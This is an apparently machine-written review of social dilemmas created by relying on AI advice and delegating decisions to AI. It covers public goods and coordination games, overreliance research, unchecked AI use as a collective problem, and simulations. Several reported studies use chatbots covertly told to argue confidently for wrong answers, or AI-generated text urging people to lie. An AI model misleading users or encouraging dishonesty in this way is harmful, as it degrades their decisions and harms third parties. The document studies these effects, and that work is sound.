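# Social dilemmas created by relying on AI advice and delegating decisions to AI

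## Social dilemmas, AI advice and delegation

In a social dilemma, each person gains by acting selfishly, but all are worse off if everyone does. Economists and psychologists have studied such dilemmas for decades, mostly with simple games played for money. People now bring artificial intelligence (AI) systems into them, mainly by asking a system what to do or by letting it act for them. Either practice can leave the person better off and the group worse off, though some experiments have found the opposite.

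Much later work starts from the definition in *Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980). Each person gets a higher payoff from the selfish choice whatever the others do, yet everyone gets more if all cooperate than if all are selfish. One of the paper's examples is a smog alert in Eugene, Oregon, when residents were supposed to walk or cycle. A single car adds next to nothing to the smog, and a cyclist breathes everybody else's exhaust, so each resident does better by driving. But when they all drive, they all do worse than if they had all left their cars at home.

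### A worked example with 20 tokens

The standard laboratory version is the public goods game, in which players choose how much to pay into a pot, and the experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it equally, whoever paid. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, used a typical set of numbers. Four players get 20 tokens each. A token kept is worth one coin to its owner, while a token paid in is worth 0.4 coins to each of the four players, the payer included. So each player earns:

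payoff = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × total contributions

If players contribute either everything or nothing, the possible results are these:

| Players who contribute all 20 | Each contributor earns | Each free rider earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |

Free riding means enjoying the shared benefit without contributing to it, and the table shows why it is tempting. If the other three players contribute everything, the fourth earns 32 coins by doing the same and 44 by keeping the tokens. If nobody else contributes, the fourth earns 8 coins by contributing everything and 20 by keeping the tokens. The gap is always 12 coins because each contributed token costs its owner one coin and returns only 0.4. But that token also earns the other three players a total of 1.2 coins, so the group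 gains 0.6.

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, state that the return per token to each player must be below one for the game to be a dilemma, and that return multiplied by the number of players must be above one. Here the two figures are 0.4 and 1.6. If the return were 1.1, each player would gain by contributing, so there would be no dilemma. There would also be none at 0.2, because the group would get back less than it contributed.

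An equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. The only equilibrium in this game is for everyone to contribute nothing, which is also the worst outcome in the table for the group.

People do contribute, at least at first. When Atella-Suri and Kube told players that nobody in their group could use AI, the players contributed 9.53 tokens on average. Nearly three quarters of them were conditional cooperators, people who contribute more when others do. Only 12% gave nothing regardless of what others gave. This cooperation tends to decline when the game is repeated. Fehr and Gächter ran ten rounds with the same payoffs, and in the last round between 53% and 75% of players contributed nothing. When players could pay to punish one another, average contributions stayed between 50% and 95% of the endowment.

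The 1.2 coins that go to the other players are an externality, a cost or benefit of a choice that falls on people other than the one who chooses. Externalities can also be harmful. Dawes gives the example of a common pasture that can feed ten bulls of 1,000 pounds each or eleven bulls of 900 pounds each. If ten herdsmen own one bull each and one of them adds a second, his two bulls together weigh 1,800 pounds, a gain of 800 pounds. The other nine herdsmen lose 100 pounds each, so the total weight of the cattle falls by 100 pounds.

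### The other games

Experiments on AI and cooperation use several other games, and the choice of game matters. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) distinguishes conflicts of interest, where what is good for the individual is bad for the group, from coordination problems, where people want the same result but fail to reach it together.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the simplest conflict of interest, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, a lone defector gets the temptation payoff T, two cooperators each get the reward R, two defectors each get the punishment P, and a lone cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. When T > R > P > S, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both defect than if they both cooperate. The public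 goods game extends this conflict to a larger group.

The stag hunt is a coordination problem in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Half a stag is worth more than a hare, so a hunter who can rely on the other has no reason to desert. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, but so is both hunting hare, and cooperation fails only when a hunter doubts the other and settles for the hare.

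The weakest-link game does the same for larger groups. In Atella-Suri and Kube's version, four players each have 20 hours to divide between a private project and a joint one. The joint project pays each player 1.6 coins for every hour given by the player who gives least. If all four give 20 hours, each earns 32 coins, as in the public goods game. The games differ when one player shirks. In the weakest-link game, a player who gives nothing while the others give everything earns 20 coins, 12 fewer than by joining in, and the other three earn nothing. Every common level of effort from zero to 20 hours is an equilibrium.

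Snowdrift, also called chicken, combines a coordination problem with a conflict of interest. Two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would prefer that the other shovel, but would rather shovel alone than stay there all night. Each driver therefore does best to shovel only if the other doesn't, so they have to coordinate on who shovels.

The collective-risk dilemma adds a target to the public goods game, and members of a group that misses it risk losing the money they kept. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the original rules. Six people start with 40 euros each and have ten rounds to contribute a total of 120 euros, which pays for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If they fall short, they lose their remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the session. Even at 90%, only about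 half of the groups reached the target.

The size of that risk changes the game. An equal share of the target is 20 euros, which leaves each player 20 for certain if the group reaches it. At a 90% risk, someone who pays nothing in a group that fails can expect to keep 4 euros. A purely selfish player will therefore pay if that payment determines whether the group reaches the target, and the conflict is over who pays. At a 10% risk, the same person can expect to keep 36 euros, so the group earns more by ignoring the target, if the advertisement itself has no value to the players. It also matters whether players know the target. In the experiments of *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, fear of crossing a known dangerous threshold turned the problem into one of coordination, and groups were virtually certain to avoid the danger. When the threshold's location was uncertain, the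 problem became a prisoner's dilemma again and cooperation collapsed.

In the dictator game, one player decides how to split a sum of money with another, who has no say. Researchers use it to measure generosity. It is neither a conflict like the prisoner's dilemma nor a coordination problem, because the total stays the same however the first player divides it.

Scholars disagree about which of these games count as social dilemmas. Dawes's definition covers the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game but excludes snowdrift and the stag hunt, where the selfish move is not always the more profitable one. Van Lange, Joireman and colleagues (2013), in *The psychology of social dilemmas*, include both because each sometimes makes a non-cooperative choice tempting, and everyone loses if all make that choice. The narrower definition has an advantage for judging AI because it separates games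 in which the same help could have opposite effects. A tool that made everyone better at spotting their own most profitable move should reduce contributions in the public goods game, where that move is to give nothing. In the weakest-link game, it might raise effort by showing all four players that 20 hours each is the best equilibrium. Atella-Suri and Kube predicted that players would respond to other people's possible AI use in the same way. Contributions fell in the public goods game as predicted, but effort also fell in the weakest-link game.

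### Advice, delegation and knowing that others use AI

An adviser is an AI system that recommends a choice to a person, who then decides. A delegate is an AI system that makes the choice on behalf of a person, called the principal. Some roles fall between these two, such as writing a draft for the person. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) orders these roles by how much control the user keeps.

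Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested this distinction experimentally in *Choose Your Agent*. Their 243 participants bargained over coloured chips in groups of three, with help from the same language model in three roles. As an adviser, it proposed a trade and the person decided. As a coach, it criticised a trade the person had drafted, and as a delegate, it traded without asking. Groups' joint earnings rose significantly only when they had access to the delegate. Since the model was the same throughout, the division of authority must have made the difference, at least in this bargaining game.

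The line between advice and delegation can blur in practice. A person who approves every recommendation without reading it is close to delegating the decision. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* also points out that AI suggestions can shape what people write and the opinions they express, even when those people have the last word. Still, a delegate can do some things an adviser cannot. For example, if the principal has to fix the delegate's instructions before play begins, delegating also commits the principal to those instructions, because they cannot be changed partway through.

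Economists have long worried that human delegates, such as company boards and elected representatives, may pursue their own aims at the principal's expense. Hila applies this principal-agent problem to AI, but adds that a system that departs from its user's wishes usually does so because of how developers trained it or because it misread the request, not because it intends to defect. In a social dilemma, though, even a perfectly loyal delegate does not guarantee a good result. If four selfish principals each send a delegate that does exactly what they want, none of the delegates will contribute to the shared pot.

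AI can also affect people who never use it, such as a negotiator who suspects that the other side has an AI system or a worker who assumes that colleagues do. Atella-Suri and Kube isolated the effect of such beliefs by comparing two sets of players, none of whom could use AI. They told one set that the ban applied to their whole group and the other that some group members might be free to use AI. Since no player had access, any difference between the sets must come from what players believe about others. Such an effect is plausible because conditional cooperators, who give because others give, have a reason to give less when they learn something that makes them doubt the others.

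### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Whether AI changes how people play an existing dilemma is a different question from whether choosing to rely on AI is itself a dilemma.

Households want to run appliances such as washing machines when electricity is cheap, but if many do so at once, the price rises. This problem exists without AI, but AI systems that schedule appliances could make it better or worse. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (2026) studies learning agents that act for people in a problem of this type. Agents that learned only from their own costs tended to settle in the worse of the available equilibria. When the designers added a reward for cooperating, the agents took turns and reached the better equilibrium more often, with costs about 25% lower in one scenario.

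Reliance on AI can create a social dilemma when, for example, four colleagues write a report together and each drafts a quarter of it with an AI system. Checking one's own quarter takes an hour and catches errors that each of the four, including the checker, would otherwise spend 24 minutes repairing later. This is the token game with an hour in place of the 20 tokens. If all four check, each saves 36 minutes compared with nobody checking. Someone who skips the check while the other three do it saves 72 minutes. Each is therefore tempted to skip, but if all of them do, they lose the 36 minutes. If the check saved its author more than an hour, there would be no dilemma, and skipping it would simply be overreliance, which means following an AI system when one's own judgement or the available evidence would have served better.

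Hila models the choice between careful and unchecked use of AI as a prisoner's dilemma, but assumes the order of the payoffs rather than measuring it. Whether a given office or profession faces this dilemma depends on who suffers the consequences of the errors, which would have to be investigated in each case.

Researchers can test whether AI changes play in an existing dilemma by comparing the same game with and without AI. To show that relying on AI is itself a dilemma, they must show that each person gains by relying on it whatever the others do, and that everyone would be better off if they all held back. A fall in contributions after players get AI advice does not establish either condition. Relying on AI can change play in an existing dilemma and also be a dilemma itself. For example, if an adviser persuades its user to keep 20 tokens that the user would otherwise have contributed,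 the user gains 12 coins and the other three players lose 24 coins in total, so consulting the adviser becomes another way to free ride.

Researchers do not yet know whether delegating decisions to AI generally raises or lowers cooperation and honesty. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the problems still to be studied. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) cites experiments in which delegation encouraged people to act for the common good and others in which it made dishonesty easier.

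### What counts as a better result

The measure throughout is the group's total payoff, or its success rate when there is a target to reach, compared with what the same people would achieve without AI. Experimenters usually approximate this comparison by randomly assigning similar people to decide with or without AI. Zhu and colleagues, for example, compare a group's earnings with a baseline without AI and express them as a share of the most the group could have earned.

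An AI system's effect on contributions should be judged against what people contribute unaided, not against the textbook prediction that selfish players contribute nothing. A system that led four people to contribute 5 tokens each would look like a success compared with zero, but it would be a failure compared with the 9.53 tokens that people in Bonn contributed unaided.

Contributions also change by a larger percentage than payoffs. In the 20-token game, each player earns 20 coins plus 0.6 times the average contribution. Atella-Suri and Kube found that contributions fell 22%, from 9.53 to 7.39 tokens, when players knew that others might use AI. If four players contributed these amounts, their earnings would fall from 25.7 to 24.4 coins each, leaving the group 5% worse off.

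A group's total earnings can be high but unfairly divided. Three contributors and a free rider earn 116 coins between them, well above the 80 earned by a group that gives nothing, but 44 of those coins go to the free rider. The total also leaves out anyone outside the group. Two shops that both keep their prices high have solved a prisoner's dilemma, because each was tempted to undercut the other and both would have earned less if they had. Their customers pay more as a result, so an AI system that helped the shops sustain this cooperation would score well on total earnings while harming those customers.

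## Overreliance on AI advice and who bears its cost

Following bad advice from an AI system can harm the user or other people. When it harms other people, the user has less reason to be careful, and a private mistake can become a problem for a group. How often this happens depends partly on what counts as a mistake, and researchers disagree about that.

### What counts as overreliance

*A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) describes a common definition based only on results: users overrely when they accept incorrect advice and underrely when they reject correct advice. This makes overreliance easy to count, but it classes a reasonable decision as a mistake whenever it turns out badly.

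Suppose an adviser is right on 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions, and its user, working alone, is right on 60%. If their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on 44 questions in 100, with the adviser right on 32 of those and the user on 12. A user who can't tell which are which should follow the adviser every time, and will get 80 questions right instead of 60. By the results-only definition, this user has overrelied on the 20 questions the adviser gets wrong, even though no other policy available to them would have done better. On eight of those 20, the user would have made the same mistake alone.

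Overreliance is better defined as following advice when the user's own judgement or the available evidence would have served better, given what the user could have known at the time. By that standard, always following the 80% adviser is justified reliance. It would become overreliance if the user had information showing that a piece of advice was wrong, for instance if the adviser cited a law that the user knew Parliament had repealed. A user who could spot all 12 such cases would get 92 questions right.

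*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formalises a similar distinction. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the recommendation, separately from the ability to tell good advice from bad. In the example, someone who follows the adviser in a random half of their disagreements gets 70 questions right and would get 80 by always deferring. After that, they could improve only by learning to recognise the bad advice.

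Overreliance therefore differs from frequent use. It may be sensible for a user to defer to a system every time, and someone who consults a chatbot only once is probably relying on it too much if they follow its advice against the label on a medicine bottle. Overreliance also differs from trust, because trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour. Eckhardt and colleagues give the example of a judge who distrusts a system that predicts reoffending but still bases a sentence on its prediction, for lack of an alternative or to hand off responsibility. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that people may also rely on a system to save time.

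Ignoring good advice can be just as harmful. A user who never listened to the 80% adviser would give up 20 correct answers in every 100. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis, with potentially fatal results for patients. According to *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people decide whether to rely on a system by weighing their confidence in it against their confidence in themselves, and they can get either one wrong. A user who is right 60% of the time but believes the figure is 90% will turn down an adviser worth following.

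Measuring all this is harder than it looks. The simplest measure is how often the user's answer matches the advice, but in the example a user who never looked at the advice would still match it on 56 questions in 100. Many researchers therefore record one answer before the advice and another after it. One measure that *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes is the share of cases in which people drop a wrong first answer for a correct recommendation. For numerical estimates, Eckhardt and colleagues give this formula:

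weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 100, is advised 140 and settles on 130 gives the advice a weight of 0.75. This weight measures how far the advice moved someone, but not whether it should have. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance that requires both telling correct from incorrect advice and acting accordingly.

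### How people respond to wrong answers

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). The study used seven problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer and a correct one that takes some thought. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer on some problems, chosen at random, and argue confidently for the tempting wrong one on the others.

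A later experiment, with 450 people, tested whether pay and feedback would make users more careful. Some participants earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. The others received neither the bonus nor the feedback. These are the shares of problems that people solved:

| | Without AI | With correct AI answers | With faulty AI answers |
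|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Later experiment, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Later experiment, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The columns for AI answers include problems on which people could use the chatbot but didn't open it. In the first experiment, they opened it on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its faulty ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny.

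The 80% figure probably overstates overreliance. The faulty answers were the mistakes the test is designed to elicit, so some participants would have given them anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better guide. For every 100 problems where the chatbot gave a faulty answer, people missed about 14 that they would have solved alone. Averaged over correct and faulty answers, people with access to the chatbot solved about 51% of problems, slightly more than people working alone, even though the chatbot was wrong half the time. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically superior system can be the best choice.

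The participants' confidence is harder to justify. People with access to the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people without it. Those who received more faulty answers were not significantly less confident.

With bonuses and feedback, people rejected 42% of the faulty answers they saw, compared with 20% otherwise. But their performance without AI improved even more, so the gap between working alone and having a faulty answer available grew from about 12 percentage points to 19. The exact size of that gap is uncertain because the unaided figures come from only one problem per person. The chatbot also stopped helping overall. People with bonuses and feedback solved 63% of problems when they had access to it and 64% when they didn't, while the others gained about seven percentage points from access.

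Shaw and Nave introduced the bonus and the feedback together, so their experiment can't show which one mattered. When an error harms somebody other than the user, the user may have neither a personal incentive to avoid it nor feedback about it.

Other experiments suggest that people follow poor advice partly because they expect too much of it. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants read game-show transcripts and judged who was lying. When they used a low-quality AI adviser without knowing its accuracy, they did worse than they could on their own, but they recovered once they learned how accurate it was. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong and accurate answers were rewarded.

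Telling people to be sceptical of AI advice may not help them use it better. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau let the quality of an AI system's advice decline during an image-classification task. Calls for scepticism did not improve people's performance and tended to make it worse. This may be because a general warning doesn't help people decide which advice to reject, and rejecting good advice is also an error. Changes to the interface, such as asking people for their own answer before showing them the advice, may work better.

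### When somebody else can lose

In Shaw and Nave's experiments, a wrong answer could hurt only the person who gave it. In *Trust and reliance on AI*, Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) studied a situation where following bad advice could also affect someone else. They had people play an interactive game for money, a version of the trust game from economics.

The three researchers had set out their plan for the game in a conference abstract, *Overtrust in Algorithms* (2023). One player, the investor, either keeps a sum of money or sends all of it to a partner. The experimenters triple any money sent, and the partner then keeps it all or returns half. Players get a new partner every round. In one round, the investor receives a recommendation based on the new partner's past decisions. The experimenters attribute this recommendation either to an AI system or to an expert. A control group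 plays without advice.

An investor starts with 10 coins and can either keep them or send them to a partner. If the investor sends them and the partner shares, each ends up with 15. If the partner doesn't share, the investor gets nothing and the partner has 30. Sending the coins therefore earns the investor more on average than keeping them only when the chance that the partner will share is above two thirds.

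Nobody can know in advance what a partner will do, so the researchers couldn't mark the advice right or wrong. They planned to check whether investors followed advice that went against intuition, using the investors' own stated intuitions and the choices of control players who had seen the same history. This is closer to the better definition of overreliance than counting bad outcomes would be.

Klingbeil and colleagues found that merely knowing that advice came from an AI caused people to overrely on it. People followed it even when it contradicted the contextual information and their own assessment. This often led to inefficient outcomes for the person taking the advice and undesired effects on third parties.

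In the planned game, overreliance on AI advice harms the partner only when the advice is too distrustful. Suppose the partner has a 90% chance of sharing, but the AI system recommends keeping the money. An investor who follows this advice gives up 3.5 coins on average, while the partner, who never saw the advice, misses out on 16.5. If the partner instead has only a 10% chance of sharing and the system recommends sending the money, an investor who follows the advice loses 8.5 coins on average, but the partner gains 28.5, so their combined earnings are higher.

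Voorter (2026), in *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers*, a bachelor's thesis at Radboud University, tried a simplified version with 71 people. They were no more or less likely to follow advice they thought came from ChatGPT than advice they thought came from another participant. This is weak evidence against the earlier result, partly because the study needed at least 104 people by Voorter's own calculation. Its human adviser was also a fellow player, while Klingbeil and colleagues used experts and showed people the reasoning behind ChatGPT's advice. People who follow AI and human advice equally often may still be following both too much.

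### Advice that encourages lying

Advice can also harm others while serving the person who takes it. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), Leib, Köbis and colleagues asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the number. The researchers paid a randomly chosen tenth of the participants £0.50 for each point they reported. Before reporting, most participants read a short text that encouraged either honesty or lying. Other people had written some of the texts, and GPT-J, a language model trained on the human examples, had generated the rest.

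Honest reports would have averaged 3.5. People who read no advice reported an average of 3.99, so some of them were already lying. After AI advice that encouraged lying, the average rose to 4.60, and the share who reported a six rose from 21% to 32%. AI advice that encouraged honesty had no effect, with an average of 4.01. Human advice had similar effects. Telling people that an AI system had written the text did not reduce lying, as the average after advice to lie was still 4.62.

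Among participants the researchers paid, those advised to lie earned about 30 pence more on average than those given no advice, so this was not overreliance, at least from the participant's point of view. The money came out of the research budget and no other participant earned less, so the experiment measured dishonesty rather than harm to other members of a group. Still, Leib and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who lied in this task were also more likely to dodge fares on public transport, which is a form of free riding.

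People may follow advice to lie partly because it gives them an excuse. Those who had read advice to lie rated lying as more justifiable (41 on a 100-point scale) than those who had read advice to be honest (28). They also placed some of the responsibility on the adviser, and as much on an AI system as on a person. But they answered these questions after reporting their rolls, so they may have been justifying what they had already done.

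The researchers deliberately produced the advice encouraging people to lie and screened it for quality, so the experiment shows how people respond to such advice, not how often AI systems give it. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) also reports that chatbot advice sways people, but it concerns their moral judgments rather than how they treat others. The source of advice may matter more in games about cooperation. In *Chatbot or Humanaut?* (2024), people behaved more prosocially after human advice than after AI advice.

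### Why users may check too little

Checking advice takes effort. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) describes an account by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which overreliance can be a strategic choice, because users weigh the value of engaging with a recommendation against the potential benefits. If people do decide this way, whether they overrely on AI depends heavily on whose benefits they count.

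Take a council officer who uses an AI system to assess housing applications. The system makes a mistake in one case in ten. A check takes £10 worth of the officer's time and always finds the mistake. A mistake that gets through costs the officer £50 in later corrections and costs the applicant £400. On average, then, a check saves the officer £5 and the applicant £40. An officer who considers only the £5 will not spend £10 to save it, although the check would leave the two of them £35 better off overall. In general:

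- The user gains by checking if the cost of the check is less than the chance of an error multiplied by the user's own loss.
- Everyone together gains if the cost of the check is less than the chance of an error multiplied by the total loss.

Between these two thresholds, a self-interested user such as the officer skips checks that are worth making. The officer's own loss from an error is a reason to check, but the applicant's much larger loss is an externality. It doesn't affect the decision unless the officer cares about it or someone else holds the officer accountable for it.

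The officer in this example may know accurately how often the system fails. Skipping the check serves the officer's own interests, so it isn't overreliance in the sense of a personal mistake, and better information about the system's accuracy would not change the decision. It also isn't a social dilemma yet, because the applicant has no check to skip. It becomes one when people who skip their own checks also suffer from one another's errors.

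The argument depends only on users giving other people's losses less weight than their own. People do still care about others, as their contributions in public goods games suggest, and a council officer may also worry about complaints or dismissal. How much less weight users give to other people's losses will vary from one workplace to another.

The experiments support parts of this argument. Klingbeil and colleagues found that overreliance can harm other people. Shaw and Nave, like *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, measured only the users' own accuracy, and Voorter measured only whether people took the advice. Leib and colleagues recorded behaviour that cost the research team money.

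Participants in Klingbeil and colleagues' study often hurt themselves as well as others, which suggests misplaced confidence more than indifference. The harm to others therefore doesn't show that people were careless because someone else would bear the loss. A direct test would keep the task and the advice the same and vary only who bears the loss from a mistake. Shaw and Nave found that people rejected more faulty answers when they received bonuses for accuracy and could see their errors. It is reasonable to infer from this that users would be less vigilant when they have no stake in the outcome, but the evidence is indirect.

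Underreliance can also harm other people, such as patients whose doctor rejects a correct AI diagnosis. If the council's system were right 80% of the time and the officer, working alone, only 60%, applicants would generally do better with an officer who always followed the system than with one who always ignored it. Applicants need the officer to check the cases where a check is worth the effort, and simply telling officers to rely less on AI would not achieve that.

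## Unchecked use as a collective problem

Colleagues who use AI systems and depend on one another's work are in the position of both the council officer and the applicant. Each can save effort by passing on AI output unchecked, but suffers from the errors that the others pass on.

### Checking as a public good

Suppose ten analysts each contribute an AI-drafted chapter to a handbook that all ten use. Checking a chapter takes its author 3 units of effort, and removing the errors is worth 1 unit to each of the ten, including the author. One check therefore gives the group 10 units of benefit for 3 units of effort, but leaves the author 2 units worse off. Each analyst gains 7 units if all ten check and nothing if nobody does, but an analyst who skips the check while the other nine do theirs gains 9. Like the four colleagues' report, this is a public goods game, and skipping a check is free riding.

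The argument that real groups face this problem has four premises: checking takes time or effort, much of the benefit goes to other people, people therefore check less than would be best for the group, and seeing others not check makes not checking seem normal. There are reasonable objections to all four.

Checking may be getting easier. Software can test a piece of code or look up a citation in seconds. If a check in the example took 0.5 units from the analyst instead of 3, each analyst would gain by doing it and the dilemma would disappear. A smaller reduction, to 2 units, might change nothing, because a check would still take more from the analyst than the 1 unit it returns. Hila also points out that AI output can look competent without being accurate, which leaves the user to find the errors, and that this takes more work for people who know less about the subject.

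The benefits of checking AI output often go mainly to the person who checks it. A programmer whose AI-written code could crash their own website has a strong reason to test it. But careful work can include one part that benefits the person doing it and another that mainly benefits others. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) gives the example of a software engineer who diagnoses a rare bug. The fix restores the engineer's own system, so it is worth the effort. Writing up the fix could help many other developers but benefits the engineer very little.

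The structure also changes when several people use the same output. If the ten analysts share a single chapter, one check is enough. Suppose that check is worth 5 units to each of them and takes 3 units of effort from whoever does it. Every analyst would rather do the check than leave it undone, but would prefer a colleague to do it, which makes this a snowdrift game. A rota would solve it by settling whose turn it is to check.

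The third premise seems to assume that people are selfish, but they aren't entirely, and employers can require checks. We can therefore expect some checking, but not necessarily enough. Contributions in public goods games tend to fall over time unless players can punish free riders, and a skipped check is hard to punish because it is hard to detect. A chapter that someone checked and found correct looks the same as one that nobody checked. However, this reasoning extrapolates from games played with tokens. A direct test would count checks in groups whose members are harmed by one another's errors.

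Seeing other people's unchecked use could also make someone more careful, for instance after a colleague is embarrassed by an invented citation. Hila notes that, to save face, someone might deny using AI, which others could take as a sign that the group disapproves. But the benefits of unchecked use usually show before the harm does. Colleagues can see that a report was finished by noon, while an error in it may surface months later or never. Whether they copy what they see depends on how strongly they influence one another.

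### How delegation could lock in

Hila's theory begins with how individuals use AI. Some users challenge every answer, and others accept answers by default. Users switch between these habits depending on how much they trust the system, how many errors they notice and how much effort checking takes. A user who cares mostly about speed and seldom looks for errors will seldom find any, so they keep trusting the system and accepting its answers.

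Unchecked use of AI may suit an individual well enough, but it becomes a collective problem when most people work this way. People who check their work take longer, fall behind colleagues who don't, and come under pressure to stop checking too. Hila calls this delegation lock-in.

To formalise it, Hila adapts work by the economist Brian Arthur on how an inferior technology can win because each new user makes it more attractive to the next:

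payoff from unchecked use = P(n) / C + r × n

Here n is the number of people who work this way, P(n) is the quality of their results, C is their effort, and r is the gain to each of them from every person who works the same way, for example because their files and deadlines fit together. Hila adds that quality depends on n. Beyond some threshold, quality falls as more people join, because undetected errors spread and people lose the ability to spot them.

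Some invented numbers show what the equation implies. In an office of 50, unchecked work takes 1 unit of effort, and its quality is 8 if one person does it but only 4 if all 50 do. Checked work takes 2 units and always has a quality of 10. The gain from working the same way as others applies to both methods. The payoffs to one person are then:

| | r = 0.04 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks, and so does everyone else | 7 | 10 |
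| Skips, while everyone else checks | 8.04 | 8.1 |
| Skips, and so does everyone else | 6 | 9 |
| Checks, while everyone else skips | 5.04 | 5.1 |

When r is 0.04, each person does better by skipping the check, yet all would be better off if everyone checked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is how Hila describes the outcome. When r is 0.1, the same equation gives a stag hunt. Nobody gains by being the only one to skip or the only one to check, so the office can get stuck with unchecked work even though all 50 people would prefer that everyone checked.

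The remedy depends on whether the situation is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Hila proposes small-group discussion, which can create mutual commitments, and organisational rules such as audits and penalties. In the stag hunt, discussion should be enough, because each person wants to check once they expect the others to. In the prisoner's dilemma, someone who has promised to check still gains by breaking the promise, so the office would probably need rules.

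Lock-in is not inevitable even in Hila's account, because a minority of careful users may keep checking, or institutions may impose standards for recording where claims came from. The account is theoretical and has no data on how quality changes as more people stop checking or on how much people gain from working alike.

### A simulation of peer influence

In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, Biswas (2026) simulated how unchecked use might spread. In each run, 400 simulated people, or agents, face 100 tasks one after another. An agent can solve each task alone, accept the AI system's answer unchecked, or use the AI system and verify its answer. Agents usually choose the action they expect to work best, with some randomness.

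The agents also learn from experience. An agent that verifies an answer finds out whether it was right, partly right or wrong. An agent that accepts an answer unchecked gets weaker evidence, which makes the AI system look better than it is. Agents that stop checking therefore learn less about how often the system fails.

An agent can learn about the AI system from its neighbours' results, and their behaviour can also influence it. Biswas calls the second effect social proof, meaning that unchecked use becomes more attractive to an agent when more of its neighbours used AI unchecked on the previous task.

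With a poor AI system and hard tasks, overreliance was about 0.30 when agents only learned from one another's results. Their levels of trust converged, but the average did not change. When Biswas added social proof, overreliance rose to about 0.51, and the share of decisions that agents verified fell from 29% to less than 1%.

Overreliance here is the average score over all decisions, where a wrong answer accepted unchecked scores 1, a partly right answer accepted unchecked scores one half, and everything else scores 0. Like other measures based on results, it counts some sensible decisions as mistakes. Biswas therefore prefers a measure called regret, which is how much worse agents can expect to do than if they always chose the best action.

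A simplified version of the model, in which people choose only between unchecked use and being careful, comes down to one equation:

u = σ(θ(su − c))

- u is the share of people who use AI unchecked.
- s is the strength of social proof.
- c is the advantage of being careful, leaving peer influence aside.
- θ measures how decisively people pick the more attractive option. At zero, they choose at random.
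- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1.

The right-hand side gives the share of people who will choose unchecked use if they see a share u doing so now. The group has settled when the two sides are equal. With θ = 10, s = 0.6 and c = 0.3, the equation becomes u = σ(6u − 3), and two groups of identical people can settle at opposite extremes because they started with different shares of unchecked use. If 40% of people start out using AI unchecked, the share falls to 35%, then 29%, then 23%, and settles near 7%. If 60% do so at the start, it rises to 65%, then 71%, and settles near 93%.

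Such a split requires θ × s to be above 4 (here it is 6) and c to lie within a narrow range, here about 0.26 to 0.34. If a manager raised c to 0.4 by rewarding careful work, unchecked use would fall to about 2%, even in the group at 93%. If the reward then ended, unchecked use would rise only to about 7%, so a temporary reward would have a lasting effect.

In Biswas's full simulation, runs that started with low trust in the AI system ended in the same place as runs that started with high trust, at every strength of social proof, so the two-way split did not appear. According to Biswas, differences between agents, chance, and changes in trust and task difficulty smooth out the tipping point. Verification then declines gradually as social proof grows stronger, which Biswas expects would be harder to notice in practice than a sudden collapse. Because the starting level of trust did not affect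 where runs ended, a temporary measure shouldn't be expected to have a lasting effect.

Biswas tested three interventions with a poor AI system, hard tasks and social proof at half the strength used in the worked example:

| Intervention | Decisions verified | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0.22 |
| Agents see when their neighbours verify | 100% | 0.07 |
| Social proof cut to 60% of its strength | 17% | 0.20 |
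| Verification made cheaper | 12% | 0.24 |

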